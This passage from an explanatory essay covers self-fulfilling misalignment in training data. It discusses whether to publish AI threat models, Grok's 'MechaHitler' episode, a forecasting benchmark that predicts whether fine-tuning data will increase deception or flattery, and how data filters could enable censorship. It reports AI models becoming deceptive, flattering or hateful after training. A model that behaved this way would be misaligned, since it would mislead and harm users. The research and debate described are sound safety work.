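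Some people think authors should go further and not publish certain ideas at all. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends that people who think of a new way for AI to cause harm tell only those who can act on it. The post acknowledges that independent researchers would then find it harder to work on the most serious risks, and that private discussion would lose the benefit of other people's judgment. It also offers some reassurance, noting that researchers needed enormous amounts of training text to produce their largest effects.

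Commenters on *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* also disagreed about this. One said that site owners have a responsibility to make it harder for crawlers to collect text about misaligned AI. Another, Martin Randall, found it hard to imagine any plausible world in which writing such text had been a mistake.

*Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, a page on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects self-censorship altogether. It argues that a developer whose AI becomes dangerous when people criticise it has designed it badly, because someone on the internet will always criticise it. It adds that silence would make it harder for the public to understand the danger and respond. It also predicts, as Raemon does, that a sufficiently capable system will work out dangerous ideas for itself.

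The website's example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. One version called itself "MechaHitler", and the next did the same after reading posts about the first. If the later version found those posts by searching the web, the example is weak evidence about the effect of training data. But the website makes a good case that developers should be responsible for addressing the problem, since they can change what a model is trained on without asking anyone to stop writing.

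### Predicting the effect before training

Any of these changes could backfire, as Jose and Stastny's documents about harmless cheating did. A developer who could predict this before training a model would save time and money. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces more than 5,000 questions to test whether anyone can make such predictions. Each question names a model, a set of training examples and a type of misbehaviour, such as deception or flattery, and asks for the probability that training on those examples will make the misbehaviour significantly more common.

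The researchers judged forecasts mainly by AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher number to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When the researchers simply asked leading models for a forecast, the best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.65. Models that forecast the effect of training on themselves scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

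The team's own system scored 0.80 by combining four pieces of information:

- γ, how consistently the examples push a model toward this misbehaviour, as rated by a language model that reads them
- B, the highest such rating for any type of misbehaviour
- α, how often this type increased in earlier training runs
- b, how often the model already misbehaves in this way.

A logistic regression turns these into a probability,

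p = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁γ + β₂B + β₃α + β₄b)),

with the β values fitted to results from weaker models and other sets of examples. The system relied most on B, so a dataset's general push toward bad behaviour was more informative than its match with a particular fault.

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to choose which examples to delete from 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations that had already passed content moderation. On multiple-choice questions, training on the data filtered this way increased misalignment the least in all four models tested, though filtering with a simpler classifier did equally well in one. But deleting the same number of conversations at random sometimes worked about as well. The benefit was also unclear in simulated open conversations with GPT-4.1, where the misalignment score rose by 0.09 after training on the filtered data and by 0.13 after training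 on the unfiltered data, with overlapping error margins.

The study covered fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples, not pretraining. An example conversation shows an assistant how to reply, while a forum thread may affect its replies only indirectly. Tice's released documents would be a good first test beyond fine-tuning, because the researchers have already measured the documents' effects at several stages of training. The forecaster would have to be a model that wasn't trained on text about the results.

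### Who decides what counts as a good argument?

Whoever sets the rules for curating data may want to suppress opinions. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship. In their view, pretraining filters are among the hardest of these tools to misuse, because a censor needs control of the training data and a great deal of computing power. These filters are also the most thorough, because a model normally can't repeat information it has never read. A censor can use a keyword list to remove text about a historical event, or a good classifier to remove text that expresses a particular point of view.

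Ball and Hackemann cite reports that Chinese companies use keyword lists to filter out text that conflicts with "core socialist values". Censorship can also spread to models whose developers didn't intend it. Western models withhold some information when people write to them in simplified Chinese, which Ball and Hackemann attribute to the Chinese government's influence over the text available for training.

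A developer could misuse quality weighting in ways that are harder to notice than misuse of a keyword list. It could rate its critics as poor reasoners without banning any subject, and outsiders would see only that the model rarely repeated the critics' arguments. AI companies have an interest in doing this because much of the debate over AI risk is about their own conduct.

Ball and Hackemann disagree that the danger is exaggerated. They argue that although governments can ban a model and courts in democracies protect free speech, laws help only where a state is willing and able to enforce them, and many countries have no such laws. They also oppose ending alignment research, because poorly aligned systems can do serious harm. They want developers to disclose their methods and data, at least to independent auditors, and better public tests for political bias and missing information.

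Developers that weight text by quality could usefully disclose the scorer, its scores for the matched pairs, and each side's share of the text before and after weighting. Anyone could then spot a shift like the one from 60% to 68%. Ball and Hackemann also want people to have a choice of models from competing developers. This choice would protect people less if the developers all used the same scorer, and many already reuse the same open corpora and quality filters.
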